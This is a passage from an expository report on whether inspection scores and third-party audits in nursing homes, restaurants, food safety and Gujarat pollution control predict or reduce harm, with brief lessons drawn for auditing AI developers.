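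The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls the investigators found. The published figures therefore undercount falls and can also make a more dangerous home look safer. Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 8, while another of the same size has 12 and reports 5. A family comparing the two online would choose the second home.

Some of the missing reports may be due to poor record-keeping. HHS OIG did not determine why homes left falls out, and a home may not know how serious an injury is when the resident leaves for hospital, although it is supposed to update the record later. Homes also failed to report 54% of falls among short-stay residents, compared with 27% among long-stay residents. That pattern doesn't fit a simple attempt to gain stars, because the long-stay measure is the one that counts towards the star rating. The figures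 are equally misleading to someone choosing a home whether the cause is dishonesty or carelessness.

HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* describes an even larger reporting gap among agencies that care for people at home than among nursing homes. CMS has announced audits of nursing homes' medical records and has begun exploring whether to add hospital claims to the fall measure. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations from its nursing home report as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027.

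Researchers can compare self-reported scores with inspection results when no independent record exists. NIHCM (2017), a health policy foundation, describes a study that checked whether nursing homes with high self-reported ratings also did well in that year's inspection and the next. The researchers then used homes with no sign of inflation to predict the highest rating that each of the others could plausibly deserve. This is weaker evidence than a hospital bill, because inspection results are noisy too, so an honest home can do badly. Self-reported scores can also rise for genuine reasons. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that a study co-authored by Tetyana Shippee found many homes raised their scores by really trying to improve care.

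AI auditors will often depend on test results, incident reports and security descriptions that the developer wrote. They could instead ask for records the company keeps for other purposes, such as payroll data on how many people work on safety, or computing logs that show which tests it ran and when. To find unreported incidents, they would need a source outside the company, such as customer complaints or reports from the victims of an attack.

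## Do better scores mean less harm?

A public score can identify dangerous sites, prompt owners to improve, or both. A score that predicts outbreaks well might change nothing if nobody reads it. Even a nearly random score could lead to cleaner kitchens if owners believed that cleaning would raise it. Researchers have therefore studied separately whether scores predict harm and whether publishing them reduces harm.

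### Did restaurants with outbreaks have worse scores?

Health officials define an outbreak as two or more people getting sick from the same food. Few restaurants ever have a detected outbreak, so researchers usually start with the restaurants that have had one and look back at their earlier inspections.

*Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) matched each of 28 restaurants in Seattle and King County that had a reported outbreak between January 1986 and March 1987 with two that had none. The matched restaurants were in the same health district and had a routine inspection on a similar date. At the last routine inspection before the outbreak, the 28 restaurants averaged 83.8 points out of 100, while the matched restaurants averaged 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak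 as those with better scores. Restaurants that kept risky food at the wrong temperature were ten times as likely to have one as those that did not.

*An assessment of the ability of routine restaurant inspections* (Cruz, Katz and Suarez, 2001) found almost no link between inspection results and outbreaks in Miami-Dade County. It compared 51 restaurants that had outbreaks in 1995 with 76 randomly chosen restaurants that had none. The two groups had similar overall results and similar numbers of critical violations. Only one critical violation, evidence of vermin, was more common in the outbreak restaurants. Restaurants with this violation had 3.3 times the odds of an outbreak, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 13.1. When researchers check many violations, one can easily stand out this much by chance.

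*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 routine inspections in Tennessee, and a small part of the study covered outbreaks. Health departments had traced outbreaks between 1999 and 2002 to 49 restaurants with inspection records. These restaurants averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection, compared with 82.2 for all inspections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

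| Place | Restaurants with outbreaks | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle and King County | 28 | 56 matched restaurants | Average score 83.8 against 90.9 |
| Miami-Dade County | 51 | 76 random restaurants | No difference in overall result |
| Tennessee | 49 | All routine inspections | Average score 81.2 against 82.2 |

The Tennessee comparison probably understates the gap. The state's average score rose from 80.2 in 1993 to 83.8 in 2000, and the outbreaks came at the end of that period or later. The outbreak restaurants scored 2.6 points below the average for 2000. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points, an average over 49 restaurants would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The data would then be compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 5 points, but not with the 7-point gap found in Seattle.

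Other research gives more support to the idea that inspections predict outbreaks. *Health department inspection criteria* reports that inspectors had recorded significantly more violations at restaurants that later had outbreaks, mostly for contamination in the building and for the way staff handled food. For three common causes of illness (norovirus, salmonella and *Clostridium perfringens*), 11 violations were more common at outbreak restaurants. McDill (2026), in *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks*, summarises a University of Minnesota review which also found, across several studies, that outbreak restaurants more often had a history of violations involving sanitation, hygiene, handwashing and cross-contamination.

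### Why the restaurant studies disagree

One reason is that detected outbreaks are rare. Tennessee had about 13,000 restaurants, so 49 with outbreaks in four years is fewer than one in 1,000 each year. With so few cases, two sound studies can produce different results by chance.

The rarity of outbreaks also limits what an official can do with a good predictor. Suppose a fifth of Tennessee's restaurants had poor scores and were five times as likely as the rest to have an outbreak. The 2,600 restaurants with poor scores would have about seven outbreaks a year, and the other 10,400 would have about five. An official who watched the low scorers closely would cover more than half of the outbreaks, but over 99% of those restaurants would not have had one that year anyway.

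Many restaurants in the comparison groups have probably made customers ill without being identified as the source. Jones and colleagues point out that most suspected foodborne illness never leads to a confirmed link with a restaurant, and that health departments differ in how hard they look. If some of the comparison restaurants were unsafe, the two groups will look more alike than they should.

The studies also used different scoring forms. Tennessee's had 44 items, 13 of them critical, but none of the 12 violations inspectors cited most often were critical. The most common were dirty surfaces that don't touch food, and dirty or damaged floors. Inspectors recorded a critical violation in 44% of the inspections that scored above 80, and none in 1,698 inspections that scored between 60 and 80. A Tennessee total therefore largely measured how well the owner kept up the building. In Seattle,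 food temperature was a stronger predictor than the total score, which supports King County's later decision to base its ratings on critical violations alone.

Differences between inspectors may have hidden a real pattern in Tennessee. Among inspectors with at least 100 inspections, average scores ranged from 69 to 92, a much wider spread than any plausible gap between safe and unsafe restaurants. Irwin and colleagues compared restaurants within the same health district, which may have removed some of this variation. But inconsistent scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Ho later compared cities and found Seattle's scores about as inconsistent as Florida's.

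Results also depend on which inspections a study includes. Inspectors who visit after a customer complains of food poisoning are likely to look harder and find more, so including those visits would make scores seem to predict outbreaks that had already happened. Jones and colleagues left out inspections that followed complaints, and the Seattle researchers used the routine inspection before each outbreak, so this problem doesn't explain why their results differ. But it makes studies that mix the two kinds of inspection hard to trust.

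The results of a routine inspection may be out of date by the time of an outbreak. Food Safety News' *Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks* (2022) describes a Finnish study whose researchers pointed out that a restaurant may have corrected the violations from its last inspection before anyone fell ill. A restaurant that inspectors warned about food temperatures might then be safer than one whose inspector missed the problem.

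Some outbreaks also have little to do with conditions in the kitchen. The link between inspection results and illness appears to depend on the pathogen, according to a study of a restaurant chain involved in a large salmonella outbreak in Illinois, quoted in barfblog's *Pay attention to food sources* (2016). If a supplier delivers contaminated lettuce that the restaurant serves raw, clean floors and correct refrigeration may not protect the customers.

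Because outbreaks are rare, researchers can instead measure food contamination, which is more common and can lead to illness. Any restaurant can supply a sample, even if it has never had an outbreak. Barfblog's *Make it mandatory* reports that British researchers tested food samples from businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and found that hygiene scores were related to the amount of microbial contamination. Contamination doesn't always cause illness, so this evidence shows that inspectors notice something real, but not how much illness their scores could prevent.

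### Nursing homes on an inspection day

Deaths in nursing homes are far more common than restaurant outbreaks, and Medicare records nearly all of them, so they allow a much stronger test of whether better scores mean less harm. To interpret the results, we first need to know whether inspectors saw a home's usual staffing. Chen and Dillender used daily payroll records to compare each home's staffing around an inspection with its staffing at least a month earlier or later, adjusting for the year, month and day of the week.

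Staffing peaked on the day before an inspection ended. On that day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours per home than usual (8.0%), nurse assistants worked 6.6 more (3.4%), and all staff together worked 23.6 more (5.9%). Almost all the extra nursing hours came from the home's own employees, who seem to have worked additional shifts. Managers also brought in more dietitians, social workers, therapists and administrators. The day after the inspection, hours fell to their usual level or slightly below it.

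The increase was larger at for-profit homes, at homes with poor earlier ratings, and in areas with more competitors or more nurses available to hire. Chen and Dillender conclude that inspections probably overrate the care residents normally receive and miss some deficiencies.

### Wrong about the level, right about the order

If nursing homes all improve when inspectors arrive, their scores will be too high, but the scores can still be useful for comparing homes.

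| Home | Usual quality | Temporary improvement | Inspection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 84 |

All three scores are too high. With a pass mark of 70, the regulator would pass home A, whose usual standard is well below the mark. But a family choosing between the three would still pick the best one, because the temporary improvements are small compared with the differences between homes. If home A temporarily improved by 25 points, it would score 85 and come first.

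US regulators need both the order and the level of nursing home scores to be right. Star ratings depend mainly on the order, while decisions about whether a home meets Medicare and Medicaid standards depend on the level. An AI scorecard could likewise rank companies roughly correctly while making all of them look safer than they are. It would then be a poor basis for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release a model.

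The ranking of homes could also have been wrong, because poorly rated homes made the largest temporary improvements. Chen and Dillender tested the ranking against residents' deaths.

### Using distance to compare homes fairly

Patients who enter highly rated nursing homes differ in many ways from those who enter poorly rated ones. If healthier patients choose better-rated homes, those homes will have fewer deaths even if their care is no better. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but not for everything that affects both a patient's choice of home and their chance of survival.

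Chen and Dillender's solution relies on the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. They divided homes into those with inspection scores better and worse than the median in their state. For each patient, they then calculated

relative distance = distance to the nearest better-rated home − distance to the nearest worse-rated home

A patient with a low relative distance is more likely to enter a better-rated home. If patients in the same county and year are otherwise equally healthy whatever their relative distance, any link between distance and deaths must come from the homes they enter. The researchers can then calculate

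difference in mortality between the two kinds of home = difference in deaths between near and far patients / difference in the share entering better-rated homes

Suppose 70% of the patients who live near a better-rated home enter one, compared with 50% of those who live farther away. Suppose also that 15.30% of the first group and 15.46% of the second die within 90 days. The difference in deaths is 0.16 percentage points, but only 20% of the patients entered a better-rated home because of where they lived. Dividing 0.16 by 0.20 gives a difference in death rates of 0.8 percentage points between the two kinds of home.

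The study needed a very large sample to detect such a small effect. It covers 5.6 million patients aged 66 to 100 who entered more than 15,000 nursing homes between 2014 and 2019. Admission to a better-rated home predicted a 0.8-percentage-point reduction in 90-day mortality (5.2% in relative terms), or one fewer death for every 125 patients. The difference in mortality grew over the first six months and then held steady for the rest of the year, so the better homes were not just postponing deaths by a few weeks.

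The method would fail if sicker people tended to live farther from better-rated homes. Chen and Dillender predicted each patient's chance of dying from age, sex, race, disability, insurance and 27 chronic conditions, and found that these predictions hardly changed with relative distance. Adding any combination of these characteristics to the model barely changed the result. The result also held when they excluded patients whose stays overlapped with the weeks around an inspection, so temporary improvements made for inspectors don't explain the lower mortality.

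The result applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance. They were slightly older than average, and only 3.5% of them were Black, compared with 9.4% of all patients. The result also doesn't mean that a good rating itself saves lives. Better-rated homes may have better managers, for instance, and the score is useful if it identifies such homes, whatever the reason.

The study is also an imperfect test of forecasting, because the researchers classified homes by their average score over the whole period, including inspections done after some of the patients had died. A family has only the inspections published so far, which would probably predict mortality somewhat less well.

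### How much a rating says about one home

Chen and Dillender also estimated each home's effect on mortality and compared it with the home's inspection rating. After allowing for noise in the mortality estimates, the ratings explained 10.3% of the variation in these effects between homes, which corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.103).

To see how strong this is, suppose a family compares two homes chosen at random. If ratings and mortality effects both follow bell curves, the better-rated home would have the lower mortality about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the family chose by flipping a coin. The rating is a weak guide to any particular home, but it is worth using if nothing better is available, and following it could save many lives across millions of admissions.

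Temporary improvements may be part of the reason. The link between ratings and mortality was smaller among the quarter of homes that raised staffing most during inspections, and it was statistically significant only among the other three-quarters. This fits the idea that gaming makes scores less informative, but a non-significant result in the smaller group does not establish that the two groups differ.

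Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. Chen and Dillender report that Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2025) measured how much each home improved its patients' health and found that homes with more stars did better on average. But results varied so widely among homes with similar ratings that stars did little to predict how well any one home did. Olenski and Sacher (2024) found almost no correlation between homes' inspection stars and their effects on survival.

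Chen and Dillender suggest that complaint investigations could explain why their own result differs. Inspection stars also count these investigations, which vary in scope and don't happen at every home, so leaving them out gives a more standardised score. This is plausible, but Einav and colleagues found a positive relationship with stars that included complaint investigations, so complaints probably aren't the whole explanation. The two earlier studies also measured different outcomes, health in one and survival in the other.

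If an AI scorecard predicted harm as well as nursing home inspections do, the higher-scoring of two developers would be the safer one about 60% of the time. Nobody knows whether AI scorecards predict harm that well. Unlike nursing home inspectors, most scorecard raters see only what the companies chose to publish.

### Did grade cards make Los Angeles safer?

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after grading began. Their study became the best-known evidence that publishing a simple score can protect people. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over whether to introduce restaurant grades and found that officials or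 commentators had cited the 2003 study in 61% of them. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted grading after the 2003 study appeared.

The original study covered 1995 to 1999 and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. As a check, Jin and Leslie also looked at digestive disorders that don't come from food, such as ulcers, because restaurant grades should not affect them.

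Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had planned to use the 20% figure, not challenge it, when designing King County's trial. But they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much from year to year for them to detect even an effect that large. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and collected reports of salmonella infections going back to 1964.

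The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the grade cards. Its main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections fell across the region. They fell just as far in Orange County, next to Los Angeles, which did not introduce restaurant grades.

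| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of Los Angeles's grade cards, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Northern California had no similar fall because it had largely escaped the regional outbreak. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of grading.

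The researchers confirmed this with a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy in that period. The estimated effect in those counties was a 24% to 27% fall in hospital admissions, the same range as the estimate for the real grade cards in Los Angeles.

### A missing term in the model

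The statistical model had another fault. A comparison with two kinds of illness and two places should calculate

effect of grading = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The original model let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in Los Angeles but made them share one trend everywhere else, even though foodborne admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising. The table shows how this affects the results when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

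| Admissions after the grade cards | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Original model's estimate for the rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The effect of grading is close to zero when the model uses the actual change in each type of illness outside Los Angeles. The original model instead averaged the fall in foodborne illness and the rise in other digestive illness there into a single change of −0.05. This made foodborne illness seem to have fallen much more in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and other digestive illness seem to have risen much more. Together, these errors produce an apparent effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%, from the same hospital data.

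If the comparison is still with the whole of California from 1995 to 1999, the corrected model still gives a statistically significant fall of about 18% for mandatory grade cards. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether the rest of California or the rest of Southern California is the fairer comparison.

### The original authors reply

Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in their reply that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with the rest of California. The fall was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of southern California.

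One possible explanation, they argued, was that the Los Angeles grades had also made restaurants in neighbouring counties safer. If so, comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours would hide a real benefit. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), a response to the reply, reports that they also accepted that results from the corrected model were "more trustworthy".

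Handan-Nader and Ho give several reasons to doubt that the benefits spread so far. San Diego residents would have eaten few of their restaurant meals in Los Angeles, about 120 miles away. Illness began falling after 1994, well before the grades were introduced. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so grades should have taken time to work, first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere. Yet illness fell just as much across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

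The researchers also added hospital data from 1993 and 1994. With those years included, Los Angeles followed the same trend before grading as the rest of Southern California, but not the north, so the south is the better comparison. The salmonella outbreak is a much more convincing explanation of the original result than a benefit of grading that reached ten counties almost at once.

This removes the main evidence that the grades worked, without showing that they failed. Compared with the rest of Southern California, the corrected estimate is that mandatory grade cards had zero effect on admissions, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better designs lacked the power to detect even substantial effects. King County's randomised trial later estimated the effect of its own ratings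 more precisely and found no reduction in illness.

Jin and Leslie also reported that inspection scores rose after grading began and that customers responded to the grades. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine those findings. But Makofske's evidence on how Los Angeles inspectors chose their deductions means some of the rise could have come from leniency.

AI developers share suppliers, software and research, so a fix in one widely used component could reduce incidents at many companies at once. If that happened soon after a new audit law took effect, people could easily credit the law. A comparison with similar companies outside the law's reach would help, but there may not be any.

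### New York's grades and salmonella

The evidence from New York City has a similar weakness. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compares the city, which introduced letter grades in 2010, with the rest of New York State. Between 2010 and 2015, confirmed salmonella infections fell from 15.9 to 10.7 per 100,000 people in the city, and from 12.9 to 11.7 in the rest of the state. Allowing for earlier trends, the paper estimates that infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state once grading began (95% confidence interval about 2% to 8%).

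However, they also looked separately at the counties around the city, which had no letter grades. Infections there fell by 7.5% a year compared with the period before grading, almost as fast as the 8.8% in the city. Relative to those counties, infections in the city therefore fell by only about 1.4% a year. Over five years, that would add up to a fall of about 7%, compared with about 24% if the whole 5.3% a year were due to grading.

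Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. Around 550,000 people travel to work in Manhattan from outside the city, so this is more plausible than cleaner restaurants in Los Angeles benefiting people in San Diego. But city residents presumably eat many more of their restaurant meals in the city than people in the suburbs do. If cleaner city restaurants were the main cause, infections should have fallen considerably faster among city residents.

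At about the same time, New York also changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines and offered more training. Firestone and Hedberg acknowledge that they can't tell which change mattered most or whether the infected people had eaten in restaurants. On the other hand, the city had recently improved its detection of infections, which would tend to raise the number of reported cases and so hide a benefit.

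Ho found that one New York score barely predicts the next, so the grades probably didn't help much by steering customers to safer restaurants. If they did reduce illness, they probably did so by leading owners to keep cleaner restaurants overall. Firestone and Hedberg cite a 35% rise in the number of restaurants with an A as evidence of cleaner kitchens, but the city's inspection schedule would have increased the number of A's even if kitchens hadn't improved.

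Studies of many jurisdictions add some support for posting results. *Foodborne Outbreak Rates Associated with Restaurant Inspection Grading and Posting* (2022) describes an earlier national survey that linked posting with fewer outbreaks. But health departments that post results may differ in other ways from those that don't, including in how many outbreaks they detect. A department that follows up every complaint will find more outbreaks than one that ignores complaints, even if its restaurants are safer. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent* (Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg, 2024) develops a method to adjust for such differences in surveillance.

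The University of Minnesota review that McDill summarises concludes, based partly on research from New York, that posting results appears to reduce illness. Firestone is the review's lead author, so its favourable assessment of New York's grades does not independently confirm the earlier study.

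## Private auditors paid by the firms they audit

Unlike restaurants and nursing homes, which can't choose their inspectors, food companies can usually choose their auditors. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes a market in which retailers and manufacturers require their suppliers to get a safety certificate from a private auditor, and each supplier pays for its own audit. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, so auditors who want their business have a reason to be less thorough. AI developers also choose, and often pay, many of the outsiders who assess them.

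CorpWatch's *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, a copy of a March 2009 New York Times investigation, reports that a private food audit could cost as little as $1,000, while the FDA spent $8,000 to inspect a plant. Congress has investigated two cases in which private auditors gave high scores to sites that soon caused deadly outbreaks.

### The peanut plant

In January 2009, health officials traced a nationwide salmonella outbreak to a Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) plant in Blakely, Georgia. The outbreak probably killed nine people. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reported at least 691 known illnesses, and the true number was probably many times higher.

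Kellogg, which bought peanut paste from the plant, required an annual audit. PCA paid the American Institute of Baking (AIB) to do it. AIB's auditor first got the work in 2007 by asking the plant's managers for their business. When he returned in March 2008, the managers knew he was coming. He had less than a day to check a factory that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. According to people familiar with the audit, he asked for more time, but PCA agreed to pay for it only in future audits. AIB gave the plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating according to Food Engineering.

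The auditor confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products for contamination. He didn't have to test for salmonella himself, and judging by his report, he never asked to see the plant's own salmonella results. Those results went back to June 2007 and by early 2009 included 12 positive tests, according to the opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009). The auditor's expertise was in fresh produce, and he wrote after the outbreak that he had never thought salmonella could survive in peanut butter.

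Kellogg believed the audit covered the test results. Its spokeswoman told Perishable Pundit that reviewing them was "an audit requirement". But PCA might have deceived an auditor who asked for the results. Food Safety News' *Kellogg's Did Not Know What It Was Getting From PCA* (2014) reports trial testimony that PCA had long sent Kellogg false certificates stating that its paste was free of salmonella.

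FDA inspectors who entered the plant after the outbreak found mould on the ceiling and walls of a cooler for peanut products, and cockroaches in a washroom next to the production area. They also found salmonella in two places, one three feet from finished peanut butter. Some workers had worried about the plant before the outbreak. When reporters asked why they hadn't pursued their concerns, they cited the audit results. A good score can therefore do harm if it persuades people with well-founded concerns not to raise them.

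AIB's high score may be due to who paid for the audit. *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (Stupak, 2009) contrasts the score with audits by Nestlé's own staff, who found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for controlling microbes at PCA's Georgia plant in 2002. After a similar report on PCA's Texas plant in 2006, Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier.

However, auditors and inspectors whom PCA didn't pay also missed the danger. Another private auditor, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave the Georgia plant 91 out of 100 in 2008. The insurer AIG paid for that audit and then sold PCA recall insurance, so it stood to lose money if the plant was unsafe. State inspectors found only minor problems and didn't test for salmonella either. Nestlé's auditors may have done better because they were independent, looked specifically for microbial hazards, or came in different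 years.

### The cantaloupe farm

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that thrives in cold, wet places. By January 2012, officials had counted 146 infections and 30 deaths, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). It was the deadliest US outbreak of foodborne illness in more than 25 years.

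Jensen Farms hired Primus Labs from a list of about ten acceptable auditors supplied by one of the farm's large retail customers. Primus subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011, days before the farm harvested the first contaminated melons, Bio Food Safety's auditor spent about four hours at the packing house and gave it a "superior" score of 96%.

The checklist included pest control, handwashing, training records and the calibration of thermometers. The auditor recorded three major deficiencies: wooden surfaces on the packing tables, no hot water for handwashing, and doors left open during working hours. He also recorded three minor deficiencies and five other failures to comply, most of them missing paperwork. The farm lost 4 points out of 100 for all eleven, and it needed only 80 to pass.

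He also wrote on the front page that the farm added nothing to its wash water to kill microbes, but he deducted no points. The farm had used chlorine the year before. The FDA later named the untreated water as a probable cause of the contamination. FDA guidance called for treating the water, but the agency had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, and Primus told its auditors to deduct points only for breaches of regulations. The president of Bio Food Safety told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions". A second auditor following the same instructions would also have deducted nothing, so this part of the score could have been perfectly reliable and still missed a likely cause of 30 deaths.

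FDA inspectors arrived unannounced on 10 September and found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the packing facility. The FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes water pooling on the floor beside the packing equipment, a drain that staff couldn't reach to clean, and second-hand washing and drying machinery that still had dirt on it after cleaning. The farm also put warm melons straight into cold storage, where condensation could help listeria grow. The farm had only just installed the machinery when the auditor visited in July, so there may have been no listeria for him to find, but he could have seen the machinery and did see the untreated water.

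The farm's owners said they had bought the machinery partly because of advice from the president of Bio Food Safety, who had audited the farm in 2010 and had also worked for it as a consultant. They said he told them after the audit that their old cooling equipment was a potential "hotspot" for contamination and that they should consider replacing it. He told the committee's staff that he couldn't remember whether he had given any advice. If he had, the next auditor from Bio Food Safety had to assess a change that his own boss had recommended.

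The audit was also the main outside check on the packing house, apart from visits by its distributor and retailers. Food Safety News' *Letter From the Editor* (2011) notes that neither state nor federal inspectors had ever been there.

### How much two failures prove

These cases are famous because people died. Primus alone carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and nobody checks how many of the good scores were right. A site that failed its audit and then cleaned up, or lost its customers, would not appear in a list of outbreaks.

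A high score before an outbreak is also unsurprising when nearly every site gets one. Each year from 2008 to 2010, between 97.5% and 98.7% of Primus's audits ended in a pass. Suppose auditors pass 98% of all sites, and consider three possible audits.

| Share of dangerous sites that the audit fails | Chance that two outbreak sites had both passed |
|---|---|
| 2% (no better than chance) | 96% |
| 10% | 81% |
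| 50% | 25% |

Two outbreaks at highly rated sites are therefore little evidence about whether audits are useless or slightly useful. They are stronger evidence against the idea that audits catch half of the dangerous sites, but weaker than they seem, since these outbreaks attracted attention partly because of the high scores.

The pass rate is more informative than the two cases. Suppose 750 of the 15,000 audited sites (5%) are dangerous. With a 98% pass rate, only 300 sites fail. Even if all 300 are dangerous, 450 dangerous sites remain among the 14,700 that passed, so at best a pass reduces the chance that a site is dangerous from 5% to about 3%. Buyers could learn more from the list of deficiencies, but executives at Jensen Farms' distributor couldn't recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

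The case reports show how audits can fail. They describe a test result that nobody asked for and a known hazard for which the auditors deducted no points. They don't show whether the auditors would have been stricter if someone else had paid them. To answer that, researchers need to compare similar sites whose auditors work under different terms.

### A trial in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such a comparison with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required factories there with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

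The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

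The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
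- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked factories under the old system. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

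| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as legal. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%.

Readings in the old reports also clustered at the pass mark, as restaurant scores do. For dust and soot in factory smoke, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, which shows that auditors were making up numbers. The new system reduced the auditors' share in that range to 39%, but the engineers found only 14% at the same factories, so some auditors probably kept inventing readings.

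Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported readings within the legal limit about 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system than at their other clients. The improvement therefore came from auditors changing their behaviour, not just from better auditors joining the trial.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

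This evidence is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 and was borderline statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had polluted heavily before and also had high levels of other pollutants.

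The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator punishes factories. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where a bad report was likely to lead to serious penalties.

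### Which change made the difference?

Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the trial can't separate their effects. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too small for precise results.

The changes may also work only in combination. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the money and still invent the readings. Back-checks do less good if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor the regulator assigns at random can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost. A trial that tested each change separately might have found that none worked.

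The accuracy bonus probably made reports more accurate. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually fell, probably because factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system, though anything else that changed for those auditors at that time could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also matter, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately when the engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

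Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

A regulator could copy much of this for AI by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. Back-checks would suit tests that a second team can repeat on the same version of a model, but they would be harder to use for judgements such as whether a safety plan is adequate. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year to complex businesses, which take a new auditor time to understand.

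### Reputation, liability and accreditation

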